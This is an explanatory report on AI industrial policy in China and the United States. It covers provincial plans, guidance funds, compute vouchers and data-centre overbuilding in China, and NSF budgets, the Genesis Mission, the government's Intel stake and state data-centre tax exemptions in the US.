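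For models and applications, China's plans are still more accurately described as a wish list than as a directed plan. In DigiChina's 2026 forum, Paul Triolo wrote that five-year plans had long since become high-level guidance, and Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, found the latest one "long on aspirations and short on specifics". "Directed plan" fits much better for chips, which Sheehan had already named as an exception in 2018, and computing capacity seems to be becoming more directed too.

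### Which targets can be checked

The yuan targets are hard to check, even though two of the three dates have passed, because the State Council gave no baseline and estimates of the "core" industry's size depend on which companies are included. A phone maker with an AI assistant, a cloud company and a maker of surveillance cameras could each be counted or left out. A claim that China passed 400 billion yuan in 2025 therefore means little without a list of the companies counted. The adoption targets have the same weakness, and the first of them isn't due until 2027. The digital economy's share of GDP is easier to track, but it covers far more than AI.

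The remaining aim is to lead the world in AI by 2030. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. The gap in computing capacity is much wider.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling equipment on satellite images and calculated how much heat it could remove, which shows roughly how much power the computers can draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They arrived at about 113,000 chips, equal in performance to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit of comparison. Colossus 2, SpaceX's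 data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity.

The estimate is rough. The 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or from about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if the figure for Colossus is exact. Two other Chinese sites may match Horinger or slightly exceed it. A comparison of single sites could also mislead if China simply spread its chips more widely, but Huawei's sales suggest that this is not the main explanation. By March 2026 the company had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, the type that fills most of Horinger. At the performance that Cottier and Bye assume, all of them together would amount to about 690,000 H100s, roughly three fifths of Colossus 2. (China has other chips too, including some from Nvidia.)

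China has the electricity and construction capacity for large AI data centres, but it lacks chips. According to the timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Three buildings now work, a fourth should open this month, and the site should reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. They think it unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls limit how it could expand.

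China could still meet its 2030 goal despite the gap in computing. The State Council defined leadership by theory, technology and applications, and Chinese models lag by only months, which is small given the fourteenfold difference between the largest data centres. China could also lead in using AI without leading in training models, and the AI Plus targets focus on use.

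## How Chinese provinces and cities carry out AI policy

China's national AI plans set goals, but provinces and cities control many of the means of reaching them. They sell land, run industrial parks, pay subsidies and own investment funds. They also compete for companies, so local AI policy is often faster and more wasteful than a reader of the national plans would expect.

### From Beijing to a city

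The provinces published their five-year plans for 2026 to 2030 shortly after the AI Plus opinions of August 2025. People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) counts more than 1,400 mentions of AI in the 31 provincial outlines. Eighteen provinces made arrangements in all six AI Plus fields, and 23 planned to expand or improve their computing infrastructure. The details reflect local interests. Ningxia plans datasets for its wine industry, and Anhui, which makes electric cars, plans an AI model for connected vehicles and more capacity at a data-centre cluster in the city of Wuhu.

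City officials then have to persuade companies to come, and can offer a cheap plot in an industrial park, a research grant or a tax break. In a legal study, *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) argue that local governments rely more on such support than on orders to get AI companies to follow national goals.

A compute voucher is a credit towards renting computing capacity. A company buys time at an approved data centre, and the city pays part of the bill. The computing subsidies in Beijing and Shenzhen follow the same principle. Vouchers cost the city nothing until a company uses them. If only local data centres qualify, the vouchers also bring those centres customers.

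A pilot zone is a city or district that the central government chooses to try out a policy before wider use. The science ministry issued guidelines for national AI pilot zones in August 2019 and revised them a year later. The main benefit to a company is permission to test AI. For example, a city might let driverless taxis onto certain roads before national rules exist. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh suggest in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* that this freedom may be the most important thing provinces provide. Cities can also buy shares in companies, usually through funds.

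### Two studies of policy documents

For *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) collected 3 million documents that central, provincial and city governments published between 2000 and 2022. They used large language models to identify about 770,000 industrial policies among them. Language models sometimes produce made-up answers, especially about long texts, so the researchers split each task into small questions, required a supporting quotation for each answer and checked that the quotation was in the document. They combined the answers of several models for the most important tasks, and they checked a random sample by hand.

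Provinces issued 45% of the policies, cities 39% and the central government 13%, according to SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China’s Industrial Policies*, a Stanford research centre's summary of the study. The summary's headline figure for the local share is 80%, slightly below the 84% that the provincial and city shares add up to. Subsidies appear in 48% of city policies and 25% of central ones. The central government relies most on regulation and rules about who may enter a market.

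The 80% figure measures activity rather than influence, since it counts a city's notice about food processing as much as a national order on chips. Cities tend to pick industries that higher levels of government have already picked. Fang and colleagues found that this link weakened until 2013 and has strengthened since. It is strongest in poorer cities. But local governments tried new policy tools first, and higher levels adopted them later. Beijing has therefore gained more say over which industries a city supports than over how the city supports them.

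The study also found that city policies usually persist from year to year but shift when the leader changes. New leaders tend to copy policies from the last city they ran. Rotating officials therefore spreads ideas between cities, but it also disrupts some of what the previous leaders began.

After a government targeted an industry in these documents, companies in that industry received 6% more in subsidies and were 2.3 percentage points more likely to get a long-term loan. Research support, share purchases and industrial clusters were associated with higher productivity, while tools that simply encouraged new companies to enter were associated with lower productivity.

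Fang and colleagues cover every industry. For AI, Khanal and colleagues gathered 580 provincial documents from 2017 to 2022 whose titles included "artificial intelligence". They counted key terms, compared targets and noted when each province adopted a long-term plan that cited the 2017 national plan. By May 2023, 24 of the 31 provincial-level governments had adopted one.

The provinces had different reasons from Beijing's. The State Council's plan mentions national security eight times, and all the provincial plans together mention it four times. Anhui's plan gives competition from other provinces as a main reason for acting. The provinces were also more ambitious. Although only about half of them set a figure, their targets for the core AI industry in 2020 added up to about 432 billion yuan, nearly three times the national target of 150 billion. For 2025 they added up to 704 billion, against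 a national target of 400 billion. (Khanal and colleagues estimated some of these from targets for other years.)

Shanghai's larger AI companies had an output of more than 637 billion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026). That is more than one and a half times the target for the whole country, probably because the figure relies on a broad definition of an AI company.

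To explain why some provinces adopted AI plans faster, Khanal and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that accompany an outcome in a small number of cases. The early adopters Anhui, Fujian, Guangdong and Shandong combined strong private companies and political connections with weaker universities. The researchers suspect that some governments copied the central plan quickly to show loyalty. The analysis covers only 30 cases and can describe such patterns but cannot establish causes. Speed is also a poor guide to a province's strength in AI, since Beijing, which is strong in AI, was the last to adopt a plan.

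### Beijing, Hefei and Lichuan

Beijing's city government could move slowly because it already had the country's best AI researchers and many of its companies. By July 2026 developers had registered 259 large models with the city's internet regulator. Deng (2026), in *China, long seen as the world’s factory*, reports that the city aims to add 50,000 petaflops of computing capacity for them in the second half of 2026. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second, and the addition would equal about 2% of China's capacity in June.

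Guangxi, a poor region on the Vietnamese border, published its AI plan early and had issued 20 AI policies by 2022, compared with Beijing's 13. Its leaders hoped to sell AI products and services to South-East Asia and held an annual summit for this purpose. Khanal and colleagues treat Guangxi as an exception because none of the conditions in their study explains its activity, which they attribute to its leaders' enthusiasm.

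Hefei, the capital of Anhui, is best known as an investor. Its government has used more than 220 billion yuan of state capital to attract projects, according to Cao (2026), in *How China’s ‘Hefei model’ spawned a chipmaker’s multibillion-dollar IPO plan*. Its greatest success is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a memory chip maker founded in the city in 2016. CXMT listed in July 2026, and Xinhua's *IPO, innovation and industry* (2026) puts its value at the end of the first day at more than 3.2 trillion yuan. State bodies in Anhui own about 40%, worth some 1.3 trillion yuan, according to China Money Network's *Chinese Province Sees $248 Billion Windfall from CXMT Listing* (2026). This gain is only on paper, since the shares had risen more than fivefold in a day and the province could not sell so large a stake quickly without pushing the price down.

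CXMT shows that local investors in China can wait ten years for a return, but not that they usually choose well. Wuhan, the capital of neighbouring Hubei, also backed a new chipmaker, Hongxin Semiconductor, which collapsed. DiPippo and colleagues cite it as a case in which political pressure and weak oversight let an unqualified company waste large state investments.

Lichuan, a small city in the mountains of Hubei, has few scientists but a cool climate and cheap hydropower, so it built a data centre. The centre has about 150 petaflops of computing power, less than one ten-thousandth of the national total. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that customers use more than 80% of it, including local tourism services and a satellite company next door. Xinhua presents Lichuan as a model, but the project does seem to suit local conditions.

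### How guidance funds work

A guidance fund is a state fund that buys stakes in companies, usually through other funds, and asks outside investors to add money. China had fewer than 100 in 2014 and more than 2,100 by 2024. DiPippo and colleagues report that the funds had commitments of over 13 trillion yuan by 2025 and had invested about half of that. Of the 1,849 funds in an earlier study they cite, only 26% had reached their target size by 2021, and about a third had made any investment.

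These funds matter more now because other investors have left. Wang describes this change in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, an article based partly on anonymous interviews with Chinese investors and company staff. Deals involving foreign investors fell from 55% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, as tension with the United States grew. New Chinese rules also cut off private money. In 2024 the state supplied 82% of the new money going into venture funds.

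In January 2025 the industry and finance ministries set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan for young companies. Later that year the NDRC, the economic planning agency, and the finance ministry launched a venture capital guidance fund of 100 billion yuan, which covers AI among other technologies. Money from the second fund reaches a company in four steps.

1. The central government puts money into a national fund company.
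2. The national company invests in three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong. Each has between 30 and 47 billion yuan.
3. The regional funds invest in smaller sub-funds. Private venture capital firms typically run these.
4. A sub-fund's manager chooses a company and buys shares in it.

The aim is to add outside money at each level. Suppose the national fund puts 1 billion yuan into a regional fund, and provinces and state companies add another billion. The regional fund then supplies 40% of the money for several sub-funds, and private investors supply the rest. The sub-funds have 5 billion yuan to spend, a fifth of it from the central government. The trillion yuan sometimes quoted for the national fund is the amount officials hope its 100 billion yuan will eventually draw in from other sources.

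The national funds can nominally wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but Wang argues that the companies that receive the money have only three to five years to produce one. One reason is that local officials change posts every three to five years and prefer to invest in projects that produce something visible, such as a factory, before they move.

Local funds also have to help the local economy. Many are allowed to invest only in their own area, and others require the companies they fund to bring some business there. A start-up in another province may therefore have to spend money meant for research on opening an office or production line that it doesn't need.

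Private managers shorten the wait further with buy-back clauses, which Wang reports in more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals. Suppose a sub-fund buys shares in a robot maker for 100 million yuan, on condition that the company lists on a stock exchange within five years. If the company fails to list, it must buy the shares back with, say, 8% simple interest a year, for a total of 140 million yuan. The clause makes the investment work like a loan that falls due when the company is least able to pay. The founder is personally liable in about two thirds of cases. Under guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, investors must use the buy-back right within six months, which gives them another reason not to wait.

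DiPippo and colleagues describe the same problem with less extreme figures. They say a fund typically lasts six or seven years, but many companies developing difficult technology need 12 to 15. They also found reports of buy-back clauses at more than half of local funds.

The State Council tried to fix this in January 2025 with guidelines under which officials should not judge a fund by one failed project or one bad year, and should excuse managers who took ordinary risks with proper care. A year later, four central bodies added annual reviews and lists of permitted and forbidden investments. After a review, the government can reduce a manager's fees. The two reforms may conflict, because managers who are reviewed every year have good reason to avoid risk.

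### Do government funds choose good AI companies?

In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) compared state venture funds with private ones. Because state funds mostly invest in other funds, they traced the money through up to four layers of ownership until they could link more than 90% of it to operating companies. They found that 1,863 government funds had invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

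Private funds cluster in rich coastal provinces. Government funds are spread more evenly, and poor provinces have, if anything, more of them than their number of AI companies would suggest. This gives some support to the official case for these funds, since an engineer in a poor province might otherwise find no investors nearby.

Government funds chose companies that had produced less software, about a third as much as privately backed companies at the time of investment. By the end of 2023, output at the government-backed companies had grown by around 500%, faster than at the privately backed ones. Their lower starting point explains some of this. For example, a company that went from two programs to 12 would grow by 500%, while one that went from six to 30 would grow by only 400% despite adding more than twice as many programs. The privately backed companies remained ahead in total output.

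Of the companies, 4,115 received both government and private investment, and in about 71% of these cases the government invested first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly than when it had invested through another fund, and the effect was strongest for companies with little software of their own. Beraja and colleagues take this to mean that direct state investment is a useful signal to private investors, perhaps because officials know which companies suit future policy.

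The study cannot show that the government's money caused the growth or attracted the private investors. Officials did not assign the money at random, so they may have picked companies that would have done well anyway. Government funds may also invest first simply because they choose younger companies. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that private investors may be paying for political connections. By their figures, 57% of the companies with government money had no private venture money. The count of software programs is also a rough measure, since it does not show whether anyone bought them. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the cost or exceed those of other policies.

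### Too many models and data centres

After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese companies rushed to build competitors. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, called this a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power. The same thing happened with humanoid robots. The industry ministry named them a priority in November 2023, provinces and cities wrote plans and set up funds, and within two years China had more than 150 manufacturers.

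Data centres are the most expensive example. Since 2022 the government has promoted a scheme to move computing work to western provinces with cheap electricity. Wang counts more than 500 data centre projects for 2023 and 2024, but many were outside those provinces. Many of the finished centres stood idle or ran at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers abandoned more than 100 projects.

The latest official figure is much better. The industry ministry put the use of computing facilities nationwide at 71.4% in mid-2026, even though AI capacity had nearly tripled in a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Wang's covers the worse centres and the ministry's is an average. A few busy centres owned by large technology companies could raise the average while many small ones sit idle. But AI use has also grown enormously, and some centres that looked wasteful in 2024 have probably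 found customers.

*Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes towns and counties still competing for data centres. Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong, has announced a 100 billion yuan computing park on a barren island, to be ready by 2030. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, has opened the first half of a centre costing 5 billion yuan.

Beijing has tried to restrain this kind of copying for more than a decade. In 2014 the State Council ordered local governments to cancel unauthorised tax rebates, and two years later it made them check whether new subsidies would distort competition. More recently the NDRC has made approval for data centres harder to get. In a 2025 speech, Xi listed AI and computing power among the projects that officials always propose and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?" In March 2026 the State Council announced a "negative list" of subsidies that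 local governments may not offer.

The repeated orders suggest that the earlier ones did not work. DiPippo and colleagues point to promotions, which still depend mainly on economic growth, so officials who leave a fashionable industry to the next province risk their own promotion. The central government also encourages the copying it condemns. After it named computing capacity as a national priority, 23 provinces put it in their plans.

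Wang concedes most of the waste but defends the system, arguing that too many companies selling similar products drove down prices, and that low prices spread the technology. The price of using Chinese models through an API, which lets other companies' software call a model, fell by more than 90%. Models on China's public clouds processed nearly five times as much text in the first half of 2025 as in all of 2024. Wang expects AI to follow the same path as electric cars, where about 400 of some 500 new companies closed but the survivors could sell cheaply abroad.

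Prices did fall, but it is hard to say how much local governments contributed. Several of the main competitors, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, could fund a price war themselves. Better algorithms also cut costs, and would have done so with 20 companies instead of 130. The argument works better for robots, where state funds from several cities paid for much of the expansion. Even there, it justifies having many companies, but not necessarily one in every province.

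The best evidence on copying is the study by Fang and colleagues, which found that cities that imitated early movers attracted smaller, less productive companies with lower revenues and profits, and made less use of research support. Some of those cities were probably weaker to begin with, and the data cover all industries up to 2022, before the AI boom. Still, the finding fits the difference between Lichuan, which used an advantage it already had, and a town that builds a data centre because its neighbours do.

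### The squeeze on local budgets

In 2020 the central government limited how much property developers could borrow. Developers then bought less land, and local governments lost much of the land-sale income that had paid for subsidies and guidance funds. Total government revenue has barely grown since. The falls in subsidies and tax breaks noted in the previous section are part of a wider decline, which DiPippo and colleagues measure in several ways.

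| | Peak | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cash subsidies to listed companies | 240 billion yuan (2022) | 182 billion yuan (2025) |
| The same subsidies as a share of company revenue | 0.46% (2020) | 0.29% (2025) |
| Corporate tax breaks for listed companies | 367 billion yuan (2022) | 308 billion yuan (2025) |
| Government purchasing as a share of GDP | 4.1% (2016) | 2.5% (2024) |

Cash subsidies fell by about a quarter and tax breaks by about a sixth. The fall in subsidies is the clearest sign of pressure on budgets, because a city can cut subsidies at once, whereas tax breaks also shrink when profits fall. Government purchasing began to fall well before the property slump, and the 2016 figure was unusually high because officials had started to count slum redevelopment and some railway services. These figures exclude state-owned companies, which buy about ten times as much as the government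 does.

None of the figures covers AI alone, and the first three cover only listed companies outside finance. But industrial and information technology companies, the groups closest to AI, had the deepest subsidy cuts in 2024. The number of new guidance funds had already fallen, from an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018 to 115 a year since 2019, according to Beraja and colleagues. Many local governments had also been unable to deliver money they had promised to funds.

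The central government can still borrow, and it has taken over part of the cost, for example through the two national funds of 2025. It also pays about nine tenths of the cost of a scheme that pays people to replace old cars and appliances, and local governments pay the rest. When the central money ran out in some cities in 2025, they suspended payments because they could not cover the cost themselves. In 2026 the government extended the scheme to more digital products, including some with AI.

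## United States: presidential plans, congressional budgets and state incentives

The White House has rewritten its AI plans with every change of president since 2016, while China's 2017 plan is still in place. A president can set much of AI policy through executive orders, which bind federal agencies, but a successor can cancel an order with one signature. Only Congress can pass federal laws or provide federal money, and the states decide much of what matters to a company choosing a site. The policies that Congress and the states control have changed much less than the presidential plans.

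### Orders and statutes

| Document | Kind | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research plan (October 2016) | White House policy paper | Trump's officials revised it in 2019 and Biden's in 2023 |
| Order on American leadership in AI (February 2019) | Executive order | Biden left it in place |
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Statute | In force; the initiative ends after ten years unless Congress renews it |
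| CHIPS and Science Act (August 2022) | Statute | In force; its science budget limits run to 2027 |
| Order on safe AI (October 2023) | Executive order | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | White House policy paper | Current policy, with no legal force of its own |
| Genesis Mission order (November 2025) | Executive order | In force; any president can cancel it |

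The research plans changed least. The Obama administration published the first one three months before it left office, with priorities such as long-term basic research and shared datasets. The Trump and Biden administrations kept the original priorities, with Trump's adding partnerships with companies and Biden's adding international collaboration. In the 2019 order, Trump told agencies to favour AI in their research budgets but gave them no more money. Congress then gave much of this work a legal basis in the National AI Initiative Act, which created a White House office for AI and a committee to coordinate the agencies. The act was part of a defence law that Trump vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto.

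Regulation changed most between the Biden and Trump administrations. Biden's 2023 order required the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump ended that requirement on his first day back in office and three days later asked for a new plan. This became the AI Action Plan, which has more than 90 recommendations, many of them about removing rules and building data centres faster.

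The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a scheme for sharing computing with researchers, survived the revocation of Biden's order. Congress asked for a design in the 2020 act, and the resulting task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. Biden's order told the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research outside medicine, to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024. Trump's officials later backed the pilot in the Action Plan. It had supporters in both parties, and the foundation could pay for it from its ordinary research budget. For 2026, a Senate committee proposed $30 million for the pilot and a House committee $25 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). Both amounts are less than a tenth of the more than $400 million a year in the task force's plan.

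In his last week in office, Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land to AI developers for data centres. Trump replaced the order in July 2025 but kept the idea. A year later, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons picked a developer for an AI data centre at its Savannah River site in South Carolina, according to a notice in the American Institute of Physics science policy newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026).

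### What Congress authorised and what it provided

Congress normally funds programmes in two steps. It first passes an authorisation, a law that permits spending up to a limit. It then passes an appropriation, a separate law that provides the money, usually for one fiscal year. The fiscal year runs from October to September and is named after the year in which it ends.

The CHIPS and Science Act shows how much depends on appropriations. Congress appropriated about $52.7 billion for chip factories and research in the act itself, so that money did not depend on later votes. For the NSF, the act mostly set limits on future appropriations. These rose from $11.9 billion in 2023 to $18.9 billion in 2027, when the limit was more than twice the foundation's 2022 budget. The table compares these limits with later events, using Congressional Research Service figures in billions of dollars.

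| Fiscal year | Authorised | President requested | Congress appropriated | Share of authorised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 83% |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 9.1 | 58% |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 10.2 | 9.1 | 54% |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 3.9 | 8.75 | 49% |
| 2027 | 18.9 | 4.0 | Not settled | |

The 2023 figure includes about $1 billion in supplementary money. Over the first four years, Congress authorised $62.1 billion and appropriated $36.7 billion, a shortfall of more than $25 billion. The gap was especially wide for the foundation's technology directorate, which is supposed to turn research into products. Congress authorised $3.35 billion for it in 2024, but it received $618 million.

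This shortfall was already large in 2024 and 2025, when Biden was writing the requests, so Trump's cuts do not explain most of it. Biden never asked for the full amount either. Congress had set rising limits for the foundation in three earlier laws and usually appropriated less, so an authorisation is best read as a statement of what Congress would like to do. For 2007, for example, Congress authorised $9.8 billion and appropriated $5.9 billion. After inflation, the foundation's budget was only about 2% higher in 2025 than in 2003.

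For 2026 Trump requested $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation, a cut of 57%. He proposed raising spending on AI by 3% from its 2024 level, to $655 million, while cutting the computer science directorate's budget by 65% and that of mathematics and physical sciences by 67%. Asad Ramzanali, a science official under Biden, argues that protecting only work labelled AI is a mistake, because future advances in AI may come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

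The Republican-controlled Congress rejected most of the cut. A House committee proposed $7.0 billion and a Senate committee $9.0 billion. The final law, enacted in January 2026, cut the foundation's funding by $310 million, or 3%, from its 2025 level. The foundation still received 124% more than Trump had requested, the largest percentage increase over the request among the five big research agencies in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026).

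The White House again proposed cutting the foundation's budget, requesting $4.0 billion for 2027. Ramzanali, whom Liu quotes, puts the cut at 55%. AIP saw little public progress on the 2027 spending bills when the House left for its summer break in July. Congress then passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally keeps spending at the 2026 level until midnight on 11 December. It does not appear to have passed a full-year budget for the foundation, so the cut remains a request.

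### From a budget to a laboratory

An appropriation gives an agency permission to commit money. The White House budget office releases the funds to the agency in instalments, its staff choose among proposals, and a university spends its grant over several years. At each stage, the administration can delay the spending without a new vote in Congress.

For 2025, Congress gave the NSF $234 million to build large research facilities and labelled it emergency funding. Trump decided that the need was not an emergency and cancelled the whole sum. This left the NSF with about $8.8 billion to spend that year, instead of the $9.1 billion in the law.

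Stopgap funding laws cause a milder problem, because agencies usually can't start new activities under them and tend to delay awards until they know their full budget. Staff shortages also slow the work. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the National Science Foundation lost a third of its staff between January and July 2025. The foundation's plans for 2026 included cutting 77% of its "rotators", researchers on loan from universities who help choose what to fund.

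The best evidence of delay comes from a House hearing in July 2026, where members asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants and "very large discrepancies" between planned and actual spending for 2026. Kratsios replied that he did not know the details and that the foundation had to be "more deliberative" about its choices, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The held-up grants equal about a ninth of the foundation's annual budget, but the money could still be spent, because grants delayed in July could go out before the fiscal year ended and research appropriations normally stay available for a second year. In April, the Congressional Research Service had warned that reported freezes on funds, cancelled grants and staff cuts could affect agencies' normal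 operations in 2026.

At the same hearing, Kratsios defended a proposed rule that would let political appointees, rather than scientific reviewers, choose which proposals to fund. Thousands of scientists have objected to it. Kratsios argued that too few proposals now pursue unconventional ideas and said awards would still depend on merit. AIP later reported that the Senate's stopgap bill would temporarily block the rule if the House agreed. If the rule takes effect, a new president could redirect research grants much faster, and the foundation's budget would become a weaker guide to what it supports.

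There is less evidence of how this has affected AI research. Liu quotes a researcher at the University of North Carolina whose computer science department limited its intake to three graduate researchers because it lacked funding. The limit began in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so his administration's cuts cannot have been the original cause.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Energy Department to build a shared platform for AI in science that combines the department's supercomputers with scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within ten years. The mission expanded a proposal for scientific datasets in the Action Plan. AIP noted that the order did not commit any money.

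The department found money elsewhere. In December it announced $320 million for the first projects, largely at its own national laboratories, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025). In March it offered another $293 million to teams from laboratories, universities and companies. Small awards were to be $500,000 to $750,000, and large ones $6 million to $15 million over three years. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank IFP, traces most of this funding to the department's regular annual budget and the laboratories' own research funds. Some came from the large tax and spending law of July 2025.

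In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects involving 342 institutions, including 157 companies and 142 universities. One project, on nuclear energy, gets $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the total. In October the department added 12 large awards and 6 small ones. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the resulting first-year total at 297. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the large awards in that round came to $159 million and that the department announced $96 million for early-career researchers at the same time.

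Also in July, the White House announced a much larger sum, more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission. *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists more than 15 agencies that will contribute grants, datasets and facilities, but it does not give the amount each will pay or the share of the money that is new. AIP reported figures that officials gave for a few agencies at the launch.

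| Agency | Sum | State of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Over $250 million | For the research awards |
| Defense Department | Over $200 million | From its 2026 budget |
| Defense Department | Over $1.3 billion | From a 2027 budget that Congress had not yet passed |
| NASA | Over $100 million | An estimate for "the next few years" |

Even if all of these count towards the $5 billion, they come to only about $1.85 billion, and most of that depended on a future budget. Probably little of the $5 billion is new. Kratsios told Congress that the money would come from the science foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Agencies seem to be putting the Genesis name on research they would have funded anyway and on some work redirected from other subjects. Nobody has published a figure for either kind.

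Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mainly as computing time, access to models and similar help. Google, for example, is contributing $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models. These gifts are useful to researchers, but they probably cost the companies less than their stated value.

A dispute inside the Energy Department is over redirected money. Darío Gil, who is both under secretary for science and director of Genesis, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the programme in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Scientists had been worried since November 2025, when the department announced a separate Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. Cho reported that some feared it would take over parts of the Office of Science, which has about $8.2 billion a year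 and funds much of the country's physics.

The 2027 budget request made the worry reasonable. The White House proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, to $7.14 billion (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*), and requested $1.2 billion for the new AI and quantum office. The two sums are close, but that alone does not prove that the White House meant to move money from one office to the other, since it had already asked for a 14% cut to the Office of Science a year earlier.

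The two sides' disagreement over money already spent may be partly about what counts as "diverting" it. Congress gives the department broad sums for research, and officials have considerable freedom to favour AI projects within them. Gil sees that as ordinary management, but a physicist whose field gets fewer new grants might well call it diversion. Settling the question would require comparing each field's awards before and after the order.

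Both houses of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request. In November the Senate appropriations committee published a draft that capped Genesis work across three Energy Department offices at about $467.8 million. The two sums do not cover exactly the same activities, but the draft is clearly far below the White House's request. In *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026), Gil said that the programme was "limited by funding", would take a decade and could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own". He may be right, since Genesis still has no statute of its own and the next president could end it. A 1991 law gave statutory protection to the best research from DARPA's Strategic Computing programme.

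### From chip grants to a stake in Intel

Unlike Genesis, the chip subsidies were protected by a statute that came with funding. In March 2025 Trump asked Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act, but Congress kept it and a few months later raised its tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%. The administration then changed the grants without changing the law.

Intel, the largest American chip manufacturer, won a grant of up to $7.9 billion under Biden and had received $2.2 billion of it by August 2025. The rest was due as the company met milestones in building its factories. That month the government agreed to pay the remaining $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion from a programme for military chips, in exchange for 433 million new shares at $20.47 each. For this $8.9 billion, it got 9.9% of the company and the right to buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its manufacturing business.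 The government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with it on most matters.

The administration argued that taxpayers should share in the gains if they pay for a company's recovery. That is a reasonable argument, and the shares were worth more than the agreed price on the day of the deal. But when the government turned a grant tied to a factory into an investment in Intel, it dropped its right to reclaim earlier payments and no longer required Intel to meet the old milestones to get the money. Intel could also use the money for general purposes.

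Ohio offered Intel about $2 billion in incentives for two factories that were supposed to open in 2025. By February 2025 the company had postponed the first until 2030 or 2031. Intel has received most of the federal money it was promised, but the Ohio factories that money was partly meant to support are years from completion.

A later government could sell the Intel shares on the stock market, though probably only gradually, as with Anhui's stake in CXMT. Until then, the government has a financial interest in a company it also regulates and buys from, and Intel's competitors have reason to wonder whether the government will treat them equally.

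### What the states offer

Most states try to attract data centres by exempting their equipment from sales tax. The exemption is expensive because servers are the largest cost and wear out or become outdated within several years. If a company fills a building with $2 billion of servers in a state with a 6% sales tax, the state gives up $120 million. If the company replaces the servers six years later at the same price, the state gives up another $120 million without gaining a new building or many new jobs.

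Tax relief for data centres cost Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, about $928 million in fiscal 2023, according to the state legislature's audit commission. The commission found that a typical data centre employs about 50 people once running, and that most of the economic benefit comes from construction. Legislators often fail to anticipate the cost of this tax relief, as they do with other kinds. In Texas, officials raised their estimate of the cost for 2025 from $130 million to about $1 billion in less than two years, as Good Jobs First, a group critical of such subsidies, pointed out.

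Whether the exemptions are worth it depends on how many data centres would have come anyway. In 2019 Virginia's auditors estimated that about 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed research on business incentives of all kinds and concluded that they typically decide between 2% and 25% of the location choices they reward. The estimates may differ partly because data centres can choose among more states than most employers can. They need land, electricity and fast network connections, but not nearby customers or a large skilled workforce. An exemption that persuades a company to choose Virginia over Ohio does not increase the number of data centres in the country as a whole. Once most states offer the same terms, each pays for an exemption that gives it no advantage over the others, but the first state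 to withdraw its exemption risks losing investment to its neighbours.

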